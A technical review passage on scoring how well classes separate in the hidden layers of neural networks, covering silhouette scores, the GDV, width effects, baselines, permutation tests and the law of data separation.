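Even when all the people are new to the network, they can be scored together or separately. A pooled score measures whether the N2 epochs of different sleepers lie close together. A score calculated within each person and then averaged measures only whether each sleeper's own stages separate, which is easier to achieve. *Enhanced tactile coding in rat neocortex under darkness* takes the second approach, calculating silhouettes for rough and smooth textures from 912 activations per trial and averaging them into one value per animal. Using one value per animal or person also stops those with many trials from dominating the result.

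### Convolutional layers

The output of a convolutional layer can be flattened into one long vector of the values at all positions, or averaged over positions to leave one number per filter. For each 30-second window, the three convolutional layers of the sleep network that adds age and gender output 374 positions × 8 filters, 45 × 16 and 4 × 32. Flattening gives vectors that get shorter with depth, from 2,992 numbers to 720 to 128, while averaging gives vectors that get longer, from 8 to 16 to 32.

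Flattening keeps differences in position, which may have nothing to do with the label. Suppose a filter outputs 1 at a sleep spindle and 0 everywhere else. Each epoch in one class contains one spindle, no two at the same position, and the epochs in the other class contain none. After flattening, two spindle epochs differ at two positions, so they are $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, apart, but each is 1 away from the epochs without spindles. The silhouette of every spindle epoch is therefore $(1-1.41)/1.41$, or -0.29, even though the filter detects spindles perfectly. After averaging over positions, all the spindle epochs have the same value and all the others have 0, so every silhouette is 1.

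Averaging fails when the classes differ in where or when something happens. An epoch with a spindle in its first half has the same average as one with a spindle in its second half. Noise from hundreds of other positions can also mask a brief response. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, instead used global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each filter. This preserves a brief response but doesn't distinguish one spindle from five.

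If the next layer receives the full grid, the flattened vector more faithfully represents the information available to the rest of the network. When the label doesn't depend on position, the average is a better test of whether the filters have found something relevant to the label. The two can differ so much that both are worth reporting, at least for the last convolutional layer.

### Recurrent layers

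A recurrent layer outputs a vector, called its hidden state, at every time step. How to use these vectors depends on what a step represents. In the sleep network with the three convolutional layers described above, each LSTM step corresponds to one 30-second epoch with its own label, so the state at that step can serve as the epoch's row in the table. If a single label applies to a whole sequence, such as a film review read word by word, one can use the last state, average the states over time, or calculate a separate score at every step.

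The last state of a recurrent layer is usually what the output layer receives, but it does not show how the classes became separated over time. The mean over time ignores the order of the states and includes the early steps, when the network has seen little of the input. Scoring every step keeps the most information, but it still treats each step in isolation and produces a curve for each layer instead of a single number.

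Such a curve can show separation long before the network can use it. Horoi, Lajoie and Wolf (2019), in *Internal representation dynamics and geometry in recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network to recognise handwritten digits from images presented one row of pixels at a time over 28 steps. In t-SNE plots of the test images, clusters related to the digits appeared as early as the fourth step, including one for some of the sixes. But the output layer needed all 28 steps. Accuracy was much lower when the researchers stopped the network early than when they filled the remaining steps with blank rows, which add no information about the digit. It also fell sharply when they added blank rows after the 28th. Anyone who scores only one step should therefore choose the one whose activations feed the output layer.

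Some networks produce an answer at every step, so activations could be recorded at any of them. In *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition*, Thorat, Doerig and Kietzmann (2023) ran recurrent networks on still images for ten steps. The activations kept changing after the network had settled on the correct class, by as much as they did for images it still misclassified. The changes shrank from step to step, but this also happened in networks with random weights. A score that levels off over time therefore does not mean that the network has reached a decision.

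Bidirectional layers read the sequence both forwards and backwards, and PyTorch joins the two states at each step into one vector. At the last step, the forward state covers the whole sequence, but the backward state covers only the last element. Joining the final states of each direction, which PyTorch returns separately, gives a vector that covers the whole sequence both ways. For a stack of LSTM layers, PyTorch returns the states at every step only for the top layer. To score a lower layer at each step, one has to rebuild the stack as separate layers with the same weights.

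An LSTM layer has both a hidden state and a cell state, which holds its memory. The next layer receives only the hidden state, so that is the natural one to score. The memory cells that *DeepSleepNet* describes as tracking wakefulness are cell states, so a score of the hidden states might not fully reflect them.

Padding can distort both the last state and the mean. In *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, Naiman and Azencot (2021) recorded 256 units over 1,000 steps for each of 64 film reviews, padding the shorter ones with zeros. Fewer than 2% of the reviews in that collection have as many as 800 words, so most need at least 200 steps of padding. A mean over all 1,000 steps would partly measure the length of the review. If the padding comes at the end, the last state also follows a long run of zeros. The analyst should leave the padded steps out of the mean and take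 the last state at the final real word, unless the network's output layer uses a later state.

The order of the inputs matters too. *DeepSleepNet* contains memory cells whose values start high and slowly decline over a person's recording. Shuffling the epochs, or resetting the memory before each one, would make these cells behave differently than in normal use. The pseudocode therefore processes each recording in order and resets the state only between recordings.

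### Dense layers and the softmax output

A dense layer outputs one vector per input, so the main choice is whether to record it before or after the nonlinearity, the function that the layer applies to each weighted sum. The most common nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces negative values with 0. If a unit outputs -3, -2 and -1 for class A and 1, 2 and 3 for class B, the mean silhouette before ReLU is 0.65 for each class. After ReLU, class A becomes a single point and scores 1. Class B drops to 0.22, because its lowest point is now closer to class A than to the rest of its own class. The overall mean barely changes, from 0.65 to 0.61. If all the values in both classes were negative, ReLU would erase the difference between them.

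Other nonlinearities can improve a score without any learning. When Schilling and colleagues multiplied their random data sets by ten and applied the logistic function, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, the GDV improved by 0.031 on average, over a quarter of its mean value. A depth profile that mixes recordings from before and after the nonlinearity can therefore show jumps that have little to do with the layers' weights. Recording after the nonlinearity is the better default, since the next layer receives those values. Batch normalisation adds a third possible recording point. A description of the method should state which point was used for each measure. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, for example, calculated their silhouettes from values after ReLU, but for their measures of single units they used values from between batch normalisation and ReLU.

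The softmax output needs its own marker in a depth profile, because it is the network's prediction and has a different geometry from the hidden layers. Its values add up to 1, so all the points lie on a flat surface with one corner for each class. Training pushes each input's point towards the corner for its label. The softmax also compresses differences between confident predictions. With two classes, a lead of 5 in the raw outputs becomes a probability of 0.993, and a lead of 10 becomes 0.99995.

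The softmax can move the GDV in either direction. In Krauss and colleagues' sleep network, the GDV improved further at the softmax output. Schilling and colleagues tested ResNet50 on images from classes it had not trained on, and the GDV improved sharply at the last dense layer, then worsened at the softmax. Also recording the layer's outputs before the softmax shows how much of the final change comes from the softmax.

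Schilling and colleagues attribute the sharp improvement at the dense layer to merging channels that were spatially separate until then. As the spindle example shows, a flattened convolutional layer can score badly just because it keeps positions separate. If the same layer scores well after its activations are averaged over positions, the dense layer may have contributed little beyond discarding information about position.

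### Distances and scaling

Most analyses use Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the default in scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*. The main alternative is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. It ignores the vectors' lengths, which can be informative. Thorat and colleagues found that the activation vectors of images their networks misclassified were shorter, on average, than those of correctly classified images. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer reported slightly better results with cosine distance, but they were using the silhouette to predict a network's accuracy on new images, not to compare layers.

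Cosine distance also depends on where the origin lies. The points (10, 1) and (10, -1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which makes them look almost identical. If we subtract their mean, they point in opposite directions and the similarity is -1. After ReLU no value is negative, so without centring no two points can be more than 90 degrees apart. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) therefore centres and scales every activation, using means and standard deviations from 50,000 validation images, before comparing directions.

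Standardising the units is part of the GDV but optional for the silhouette. Schilling and colleagues argue that it removes the main objection to Euclidean distance in spaces with many dimensions. It removes differences in scale, but it can amplify noise, because a unit with only small, random variation then counts as much as an informative one. Together, many such units add roughly the same amount to every squared distance, which pulls the silhouette towards 0, as in the earlier t-SNE example. The silhouette is worth calculating both with and without standardising, and a large difference is a reason to inspect the units that barely vary.

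### Large layers and many inputs

Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens the vectors by keeping only the directions in which the points vary most. It can reduce any 2,000 points to 1,999 dimensions without changing the Euclidean distances between them, even if the layer has 240,000 outputs. To go below that, PCA discards the directions with the least variance, regardless of the labels. The silhouette can rise if those directions contain mostly noise, or fall if they contain the difference between the classes. Because the same number of components may cover 95% of the variance in one layer and 40% in another, the share of variance kept should appear next to each score.

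Reducing the data with t-SNE before scoring is a mistake. *Leveraging synthetic data produced from museum specimens* calculates silhouettes from t-SNE coordinates for networks that identify species. Data with almost any silhouette can produce the same t-SNE plot, so a silhouette calculated this way doesn't measure how well the layer separates the classes.

PCA makes each distance faster to calculate, but it does not reduce the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the number of inputs. For 100,000 inputs, a full table of distances takes 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. Subsampling is the simplest remedy, since a quarter of the inputs form only a sixteenth of the pairs. scikit-learn's silhouette function can draw the sample, but it ignores the classes, and without a fixed random seed it draws different inputs for each layer. Choosing the sample once and using it for every layer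 is safer. If memory is the only obstacle, calculating the silhouette in batches avoids storing the whole table, and NVIDIA offers a function for this.

Replacing the pairwise distances with distances to class centres is much faster but gives a different score. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* does this and still calls the result a silhouette index. Its index compares the average distance from a class's points to their centre with the average distance between centres. In the six-point example from the previous section, this version gives 0.87, while the standard silhouette gives 0.725.

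*NuGraph2 with Explainability* (Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues, 2025) used both subsampling and PCA. NuGraph2 classifies the deposits of energy that particles leave in a neutrino detector. It treats each deposit as a node in a graph, and an encoder turns each node into a vector. The nodes then exchange information with their neighbours in five rounds. The researchers recorded the trained network's activations after the encoder and after rounds one, three and five. They used 25% of the validation data, reduced the activations to 30 principal components, and calculated the mean silhouette of each class. Hardware memory determined both the sample size and the number of components.

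All the silhouette scores were tiny, between 0.003 and 0.012, although the network identifies particle type with 95% accuracy. All six classes scored lower after the first round than after the encoder, and five of the six improved between the third and fifth rounds. The exception was the Michel electrons, the rarest class and the one the network classifies worst. Their score fell from 0.0098 after the encoder to 0.0034 at the end. Voetberg and colleagues take the late improvement as support for using five rounds, but the improvement is only a few thousandths on a scale that runs to 1, and they report no margin of error. Repeating the calculation on several subsamples would show whether changes this small exceed sampling noise.

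## Making scores comparable between layers

The layers in a depth profile may differ in width by a factor of a hundred. Width can change a separation score even when the classes are equally easy to tell apart in every layer. A fixed nonlinearity, the choice of test inputs or the random initial weights can also change the score.

### How extra units lower the silhouette

Suppose two equally large classes follow Gaussian distributions in which the units are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The class means are 6 apart on one unit and identical on every other unit, so the other units contribute only noise. The best classifier ignores them and places its threshold halfway between the two means on the first unit. Each mean is 3 standard deviations from the threshold, so the classifier is right 99.87% of the time, whether the layer has ten units or a thousand.

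The silhouette gives every unit the same weight, so it cannot ignore the noise. For two points in the same class, the squared difference on any one unit averages 1 + 1 = 2, which adds up to $2D$ over $D$ units. For two points in different classes, the useful unit adds another $6^2 = 36$. Using root-mean-square distances, which make the sum easy, the silhouette is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{b}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2D}{2D+36}}$$

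With 10 units, $a$ is 4.47 and $b$ is 7.48, so the silhouette is 0.40. With 1,000 units, $a$ is 44.72 and $b$ is 45.12, so the silhouette is 0.009. Once the noise dominates, the score is roughly $9/D$, so a layer with ten times as many units scores about a tenth as much. On a depth profile, this would look like a sharp drop in separability, even though the classes are as separable as before.

Whether a wider layer scores worse depends on how much information its extra units add about the classes. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) discusses two ways of adding dimensions to a pair of Gaussian classes. If the class means differ on only one axis, the classes stay equally hard to tell apart, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, stays constant. If the means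 differ on every axis, each new axis makes the classes easier to tell apart. In the paper's simulations of the first case, distance-based tests became steadily worse at detecting a real difference as the number of dimensions grew.

*How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (Powell, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Of 24 clustering scores, all but one remained as sensitive or became more sensitive as the number of dimensions increased from 5 to 350. But Powell drew the cluster centres at random between -10 and 10 on every axis, with a standard deviation of 1 within clusters, so each added axis increased the separation between clusters. By the calculation above, two such clusters would have a silhouette of about 0.83 whatever the number of dimensions. Even when half the axes were irrelevant, the other half kept adding information. Powell also measured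 how clearly a score identifies the correct number of clusters within one space, which doesn't require its values to be comparable between spaces.

*Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) found that clustering scores performed better as informative dimensions were added, but only up to a point. It proposes that distances eventually become so similar that the harm outweighs the benefit of the added information. A hidden layer could be on either side of that point, so no fixed correction for width will work.

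### The GDV and the number of units

Schilling and colleagues divide the GDV by $\sqrt{D}$ and conclude that this makes layers of different widths directly comparable. Metzner, Schilling and Krauss (2023) repeat the claim in *Beyond Labels*, and it has spread to research on language models. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) even calls the GDV "scaling and transformation invariant", although rotating the activations can change it.

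The claim is true when a layer contains copies of the same units. If every unit appears $k$ times, all squared distances grow by a factor of $k$, so all distances grow by $\sqrt{k}$. The divisor $\sqrt{D}$ grows by the same factor, so the GDV stays the same. In a demonstration, Schilling and colleagues turned each point $(x, y)$ into $(x, y, y)$, and later added more dimensions, without changing the score. They copied only one of the two axes, but this made no difference because both axes in their example separate the classes equally well.

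Adding noise units gives a different result. In the example above, the useful unit has a variance of 1 within each class, and the class means lie 3 on either side of the overall mean, so its total variance is $1 + 3^2 = 10$. The GDV's first step divides its values by $2\sqrt{10}$, and therefore its squared differences by 40. These average 2/40 = 0.05 within a class and 38/40 = 0.95 between classes. A noise unit has a variance of 1, so its squared differences average 2/4 = 0.5 in both cases. This gives

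$$\mathrm{GDV}=\frac{\sqrt{0.05+0.5(D-1)}-\sqrt{0.95+0.5(D-1)}}{\sqrt{D}}$$

With 10 units the GDV is (2.133 - 2.335)/3.162, or -0.064. With 1,000 units it is -0.0006.

| Units | Silhouette | GDV | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | -0.75 | 99.87% |
| 10 | 0.40 | -0.064 | 99.87% |
| 100 | 0.079 | -0.0064 | 99.87% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | -0.0006 | 99.87% |

Dividing by $\sqrt{D}$ turns the sum over units into an average, so the GDV describes how well a typical unit separates the classes. Two layers whose typical units separate the classes equally well get the same GDV, even if one layer as a whole is far more useful for telling the classes apart. For example, Schilling and colleagues reported a GDV of -0.14 for two overlapping classes whose means differ by one standard deviation on each of two axes. The best possible classifier labels 76% of those points correctly. With 1,000 such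 units, each with its own independent noise, the GDV would still be -0.14, but the classifier would make almost no errors.

Redundant units can also improve a score. Replacing the useful unit in the ten-unit layer with nine identical copies of it improves the GDV from -0.064 to -0.33 and the silhouette from 0.40 to 0.68, although the copies add no new information.

Equal widths therefore do not guarantee a fair comparison. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) calculates the GDV for every layer of BERT, a language model whose layers all have 768 units. Width cannot explain the differences in GDV between these layers, but the share of units that carry information about the labels may still vary. Reducing every layer to the same number of random mixtures of its units does not help either. On average, this shrinks the distances within and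 between classes by the same factor, so the silhouette of 0.009 stays about the same.

A better remedy is to compare the separation with how much it varies by chance. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) points out that a similarity measure is uninformative if it returns 0.9 for both related and unrelated pairs. The useful quantity is the gap between the two groups relative to their spread or to the values that shuffled pairs produce.

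In the example, the mean squared distance between classes exceeds that within classes by 36 at any width. With 500 points per class, repeatedly shuffling the labels gives differences centered around 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 for 10 units and 0.19 for 1,000. The real difference is about 610 standard deviations above chance in the narrow layer and 190 in the wide one. The wide layer still looks worse, but by a factor of three, whereas its silhouette is 45 times lower and its GDV 100 times closer to 0. The number of standard deviations above chance grows with the number of inputs, so every layer must be scored on the same inputs.

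### Changes that need no training

Schilling and colleagues used their 10,000 random data sets, which had 2 to 10 dimensions, to measure how much an untrained layer changes the GDV. Multiplying each data set by a random matrix, which imitates the layer's weights, raised the GDV by 0.008 on average, meaning slightly worse separation. When they also applied the logistic function, the GDV rose by 0.011. Matrices that doubled the number of dimensions gave the same results, which fits the copying argument, since the new axes were mixtures of the old ones and added no noise.

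By contrast, leaving the axes unmixed, multiplying all values by ten and applying the logistic function improved the GDV by the 0.031 mentioned earlier. Scaling alone cannot change the GDV, because z-scoring cancels it. The improvement must come from the logistic function, probably because it pulls in extreme values, making the classes more compact. These data sets were much smaller than real layers, so the size of the effect in a network is unknown.

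Real networks contain several such operations, and a single operation can improve one aspect of separation while making another worse. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) examined two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16. ReLU usually reduced the radius of the classes but spread them over more dimensions. Max pooling reduced both radius and dimension, but usually made the class centres more correlated.

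### Baselines for every layer

The GDV of the raw input measures how well the classes were separated before the network processed the data. In Schilling and colleagues' study, the test images had an input GDV of about -0.15 for fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and -0.03 for CIFAR-10. So a hidden layer that scores -0.15 on fashion-MNIST may have added no separation.

The shuffled-label baseline is the score expected if the labels had nothing to do with the activations. To estimate it, one keeps the activations fixed, shuffles the labels and recalculates the score, perhaps 1,000 times. The share of shuffled scores at least as good as the real one is the p-value of a permutation test. The average shuffled score is 0 for the GDV, as Metzner and colleagues found for artificial clusters of any width. For the silhouette, it is slightly below 0 when there are more than two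 classes, because each point is compared with whichever other class is nearest.

In sleep recordings, neighbouring epochs usually share a stage. Shuffling the labels one by one breaks up these runs of identical labels, which makes the chance scores vary too little. Rotating each night's sequence of labels by a random amount instead keeps the runs intact.

For some measures, the score expected by chance depends heavily on the sample. Cohen and colleagues measured classification capacity, roughly the number of classes per unit that a hyperplane can still divide into two arbitrary groups. For classes of $M$ random points each, capacity is $2/M$, so small classes score better by chance alone. Classes limited to their 10% most typical images had a higher capacity than full classes of roughly 1,000 images. Relative to the shuffled baseline, however, the full classes improved more from the input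 to the last layers.

The untrained baseline shows how much of the profile comes from the architecture. When Cohen and colleagues ran the same images through AlexNet with random weights, capacity improved very little from layer to layer, so most of the improvement in the trained network came from training. But random weights can also change how the classes are arranged. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) notes that in an earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, random weights moved the closest points of different classes nearer together and the farthest points of the same class further apart. The baseline therefore has to use the same architecture and inputs as the trained network.

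*Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats* (Vinken and Op de Beeck, 2021) shows why untrained networks are a useful control. Vinken and Op de Beeck trained linear classifiers on the layers of image networks, using tasks from earlier experiments with rats. Classifiers on untrained networks also did well at recognising two objects at new sizes and angles, so success on that task is no evidence of learned features. When the task was to tell videos of rats from videos of other moving objects, the untrained networks stayed below the rats' performance in every layer, so the success of the trained networks' later layers depended on training.

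### Several networks, several people

Training the same architecture from different random weights produces a different network. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were all between 84.4% and 85.9%. For each layer, the researchers calculated the distances between 1,000 test images and compared these distances between networks. In the last layer, the distances in different networks shared only 44% of their variance. The distances between class centres shared 88%, so the networks differed mainly in how they arranged the images within each class.

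This is fairly reassuring for separation scores, which average over the images in a class, but it does not show that the scores agree. One trained network is enough for a claim about that network, but a claim about an architecture requires networks trained from several seeds, with the score for each seed shown.

The test inputs are a sample too. In sleep data, the independent units are people rather than epochs, because epochs from the same person resemble each other. With test recordings from 14 people, one recording each, one draws 14 recordings at random with replacement and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores give an interval. To compare two layers, one should calculate the difference between their scores in every draw, because both layers process the same people and their scores rise and fall together, which separate intervals don't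 take into account.

If a recording is drawn twice, each of its epochs has an exact copy at distance 0, so any score based on distances makes the classes look more compact than they are. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) handles the same problem in comparisons of brain activity patterns by leaving out the distances between an item and its own copy.

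They also show how to generalise to new people and new stimuli at once. The same reasoning applies to people and training seeds. Resampling only the people gives a variance $V_p$, which includes the random noise of the measurement. Resampling only the seeds gives $V_s$, which includes the noise again. Resampling both gives $V_{ps}$, which contains the noise three times, so the interval is too wide. The corrected variance counts the noise once:

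$$V = 2(V_p+V_s)-V_{ps}$$

### Testing a change between layers

Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, combine most of these controls in one method. They measure each pair of classes with the Henze–Penrose statistic. To calculate it, one connects all the points of both classes with the shortest possible network of straight links, called a minimal spanning tree. One then counts the links $S$ that join points of different classes. For classes of $n$ and $m$ points,

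$$H = 1-S\,\frac{n+m}{2nm}$$

$H$ is about 0 when the classes are completely mixed and close to 1 when they are far apart. In the earlier six-point example, the tree is a chain with a single link between the classes, so $H = 1 - 6/18 = 0.67$. This is the highest value possible with three points per class. $H$ still depends on ordinary distances, so noise units dilute it too.

Ten classes form 45 pairs, so each layer yields 45 values of $H$. To compare two layers, the researchers calculated the difference between their mean values and applied a Fisher permutation test. The test pools the 90 values, splits them at random into two groups of 45, and records how often the difference between the group means is at least as large as the observed difference. They used 50,000 random splits and called a change significant if the p-value was below 0.025.

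The method was tested on a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained five times on each of three tasks: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 with randomly assigned labels. The raw pixels already separated the digits almost perfectly, with all values above 0.9. For CIFAR-10, the raw-pixel values ranged from about 0.05 for cats and dogs to nearly 0.8 for frogs and ships.

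Before training, most layers left the mean of $H$ almost unchanged, but the last dense layer, which reduces 512 units to 10, lowered it by 0.14 to 0.23 when measured with the true labels. If training made this layer only preserve the separation, it would therefore still do better than random weights.

When networks were trained on random labels, memorisation raised the mean separation score in the last dense layer to almost exactly 1 on the training images, but no layer consistently improved separation on new images. This test differs from the shuffled-label baseline, in which the labels are shuffled after training.

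With the true CIFAR-10 labels and new images, only the last pooling layer and the last dense layer produced significant improvements in most of the five networks. The pooling result depends on where one records, because the ReLU just before pooling lowered the mean by 0.03 to 0.12 and pooling then raised it by 0.06 to 0.15. Together, the two steps gained only 0.03 to 0.07. The last dense layer's gain ranged from 0.06 to 0.12 across the five networks, a twofold difference due to the random seed.

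The p-values need some caution because the 45 pairs are not independent. Each class belongs to nine pairs, so one unusual class affects nine values. For networks trained on random labels, there is no real separation to find in new images, yet 6 of the 70 tests on those images were significant. Chance alone should produce about two, and the excess is probably due to the shared classes. On the other hand, pooling the values ignores that both layers contain the same 45 pairs. Some pairs, such as cats and dogs, are hard to separate in both layers, and this variation between pairs can hide a small but consistent change.

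When the data come from many people, a simpler test avoids both problems. It uses the difference between each person's scores in the two layers. If the layers were equivalent, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so we can flip the signs at random and check how often the average is at least as far from 0 as the observed average. With 14 people, there are 16,384 combinations of signs, so p-values can be as low as about 0.0001. If we test every pair of consecutive layers, the significance threshold should be stricter, because some differences will look significant by chance.

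Even a tiny p-value shows only that the score changed. The difference between silhouettes of 0.40 and 0.009 in the earlier example would be significant in any of these tests, although the classes are equally separable in both layers. Also testing each layer's gain over the untrained network helps, because the gain excludes the part of the width effect that exists before training.

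## How separation changes with depth in feedforward networks and transformers

In a feedforward network, activations pass only from input to output. The simplest kind consists entirely of dense layers. In the study that introduced the GDV (posted in 2018, revised in 2019), Schilling and colleagues trained networks of 15 dense layers on MNIST, fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then scored the test images in every layer to plot depth profiles. The profiles were almost identical whether every layer had 256 units or the width fell steadily from 256 to 116.

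### Three phases in dense networks

The GDV went through up to three phases. At first it stayed flat or got worse, then it improved quickly for about five layers, and finally it levelled off or improved slowly.

| Data set | Layers before the improvement | Layers of rapid improvement | GDV at the end of the rapid phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 5 | -0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 5 | -0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5 | -0.1 |

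Schilling and colleagues call the slow start an "energy barrier". They suggest that complex images need preparatory transformations, which may mix the classes before later layers separate them. The slow start lengthened with the difficulty of the three data sets, but the data cannot be the only cause, because a 15-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST went through all three phases, whereas the dense networks had no slow start on MNIST.

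Part of this shape may come from the GDV's scale. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and each layer divides the ratio of within-class to between-class variance by ten, so that every layer makes the same proportional progress. After the GDV's first step, each unit has a total variance of 1/4, which consists of a within-class part $w$ and a between-class part $b$. With root-mean-square distances,

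$$\mathrm{GDV}\approx\sqrt{2w}-\sqrt{2w+\frac{2K}{K-1}\,b}$$

| $w/b$ | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDV | -0.004 | -0.036 | -0.226 | -0.529 | -0.675 |

The GDV barely changes in the first layers, then improves quickly, then slows down as it nears its limit of -0.75. The raw CIFAR-10 images have a GDV of only about -0.03, so it would improve slowly at first even if every layer increased separation by the same proportion. But the GDV's scale cannot explain why the GDV sometimes gets worse, or why its improvement slows at -0.1 on CIFAR-10, far from the limit. Plotting the logarithm of the trace ratio next to the GDV would show which changes in slope are not caused by the GDV's scale.

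Schilling and colleagues also trained dense networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10. All four profiles followed the same curve, with the shallower networks stopping earlier on it rather than fitting the whole separation into fewer layers. This result comes from one data set and a visual comparison of the curves.

Across the three data sets, test accuracy was higher when the last layer had a better GDV. This is weak evidence that the GDV predicts accuracy, because the data sets differ so much in difficulty that almost any sensible score would rank them the same way.

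### Separation without labels

Classes can also separate in a network that never receives their labels. A deep belief network is a stack of layers trained one at a time, each to model the output of the layer below. When Schilling and colleagues trained one on MNIST, the GDV improved for about 30 layers and then slowly worsened. Digits with distinctive shapes (0, 1 and 6) started better separated and improved faster than the similar-looking 4, 7 and 9.

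To see what each layer represented, the researchers took its activations for each test image, set the most active tenth of the units to one and the rest to zero, and ran the result backwards through the network to the input. They averaged the resulting pictures for each digit. The averages were blurry for the early layers, clearest around layer 30 and blurrier again in later layers, in line with the GDV.

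Separation probably improves because images of the same digit resemble one another, so a layer that compresses the common patterns also brings those images closer together. The researchers suspect that the deepest layers over-generalise and merge digits again, because the late worsening disappeared when the network received only a subset of the digits. An untrained belief network would have been a useful control. The random layers described in the previous section made the GDV slightly worse on average, which suggests that the improvement requires learning.

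Training on labels does not guarantee that separation improves gradually with depth for other classes. ResNet50 was trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. On images from a different collection, Caltech-101, its GDV did not improve rapidly at any stage before it changed sharply at the last dense layer. Schilling and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the images and the mismatch between the two collections.

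### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, report a simpler pattern: each layer reduces the within-class variation, relative to the differences between classes, by roughly the same factor. They measure this with a quantity they call separation fuzziness:

$$D_l=\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{+}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance matrix of the points in layer $l$ around their own class centres, and $\Sigma_B$ is that of the class centres around the overall mean. The centres of $K$ classes differ in at most $K-1$ directions, so $\Sigma_B$ usually has no inverse. The plus sign stands for the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only along the directions in which the centres differ. Lower fuzziness means better separation.

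Fuzziness excludes variation in all other directions, so noise units hardly affect it. In the previous section's example, the class means differ by 6 on one unit, and all the other units contain only noise. The between-class variance on the useful unit is $3^2=9$ and the within-class variance is 1, so the fuzziness is 1/9. Increasing the layer from ten units to a thousand doesn't change the fuzziness, but it lowers the trace ratio from 0.9 to 0.009.

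The law states that fuzziness shrinks geometrically with depth:

$$D_l\approx\rho^{\,l}D_0,\qquad 0<\rho<1$$

A plot of the logarithm of the fuzziness against the layer number should therefore be a straight line. He and Su tested this on fashion-MNIST with dense networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers, each trained with three optimisation methods. The correlation between the logarithm and the layer number ranged from -0.997 to -1.000 across the nine networks. In one 20-layer network, $\rho$ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers and fell to about 2% of its original value after 19 layers.

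Layers can contribute unequally even when the correlation is this strong. If progress per layer grew steadily through a 20-layer network, so that the last layers contributed almost twice as much as the first, the correlation would still be about -0.997.

The law holds only for the training data late in training. In an untrained network, fuzziness may increase with depth. During training, the early layers improve first and the later ones catch up. In a 20-layer network, the straight line began to appear after about 100 of 600 passes through the training data. The law did not appear without batch normalisation or when the layers were too narrow, with 20 units each.

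Convolutional networks such as AlexNet follow the law less exactly. In residual networks, it holds from block to block but not from layer to layer. A block is a natural unit in these networks, but choosing a unit because the law holds for it makes the law easier to confirm. According to an earlier draft of the paper, the law does not seem to hold for BERT, possibly because language models build up features of single tokens rather than whole sentences.

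He and Su offer a reason why it may be desirable for every layer to reduce the fuzziness by the same factor. Suppose two layers together reduce it to 1/16 of its initial value. Their factors could be equal, at 1/4 and 1/4, or unequal, at 1/2 and 1/8. If a disturbance of the weights adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ to both factors, the product rises by about $0.5\varepsilon$ in the equal case and $0.625\varepsilon$ in the unequal one. For any number of layers, equal factors make the network's total separation least sensitive to such a disturbance. The argument assumes that the disturbance is the same size in every layer, which they concede is improbable.

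The law conflicts with the shared curve that Schilling and colleagues found for networks of different depths. If every layer reduces fuzziness by the same factor, a shallow network has to make more progress per layer than a deep one. For an 8-layer network to reach the same final fuzziness as the 20-layer network above, $\rho$ would have to be about 0.58. After three layers, the 8-layer network would have 20% of its initial fuzziness left and the 20-layer network 55%, so they could not follow the same curve. He and Su actually found that the 8-layer networks ended with lower fuzziness than the 20-layer ones.

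The two studies use different scores and partly different data. Schilling and colleagues also do not mention batch normalisation, which the law depends on. Calculating both scores on the same networks, with and without batch normalisation, would show which difference matters.

### Why some networks divide the work unevenly

Mathematical support for even progress comes from deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity, so the whole network is a product of weight matrices. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses them under strict assumptions: the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and equal in scale), all layers except the last have the same width, every weight matrix starts as a rotation multiplied by a small number $\varepsilon$, and gradient descent minimises the squared error.

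They prove that training then changes each weight matrix only within a small subspace, whose dimension for classification is twice the number of outputs. In all other directions, each layer still multiplies its input by at most $\varepsilon$.

A simplified version of the argument explains the constant factor. Suppose all training inputs have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The differences between members of a class are then at right angles to the differences between class centres. If training raises each layer's multiplier to $\sigma$ along the directions in which the class centres differ and leaves it at $\varepsilon$ elsewhere, every layer multiplies the ratio of within-class to between-class variance by $(\varepsilon/\sigma)^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $\sigma=1$, this factor is 0.09.

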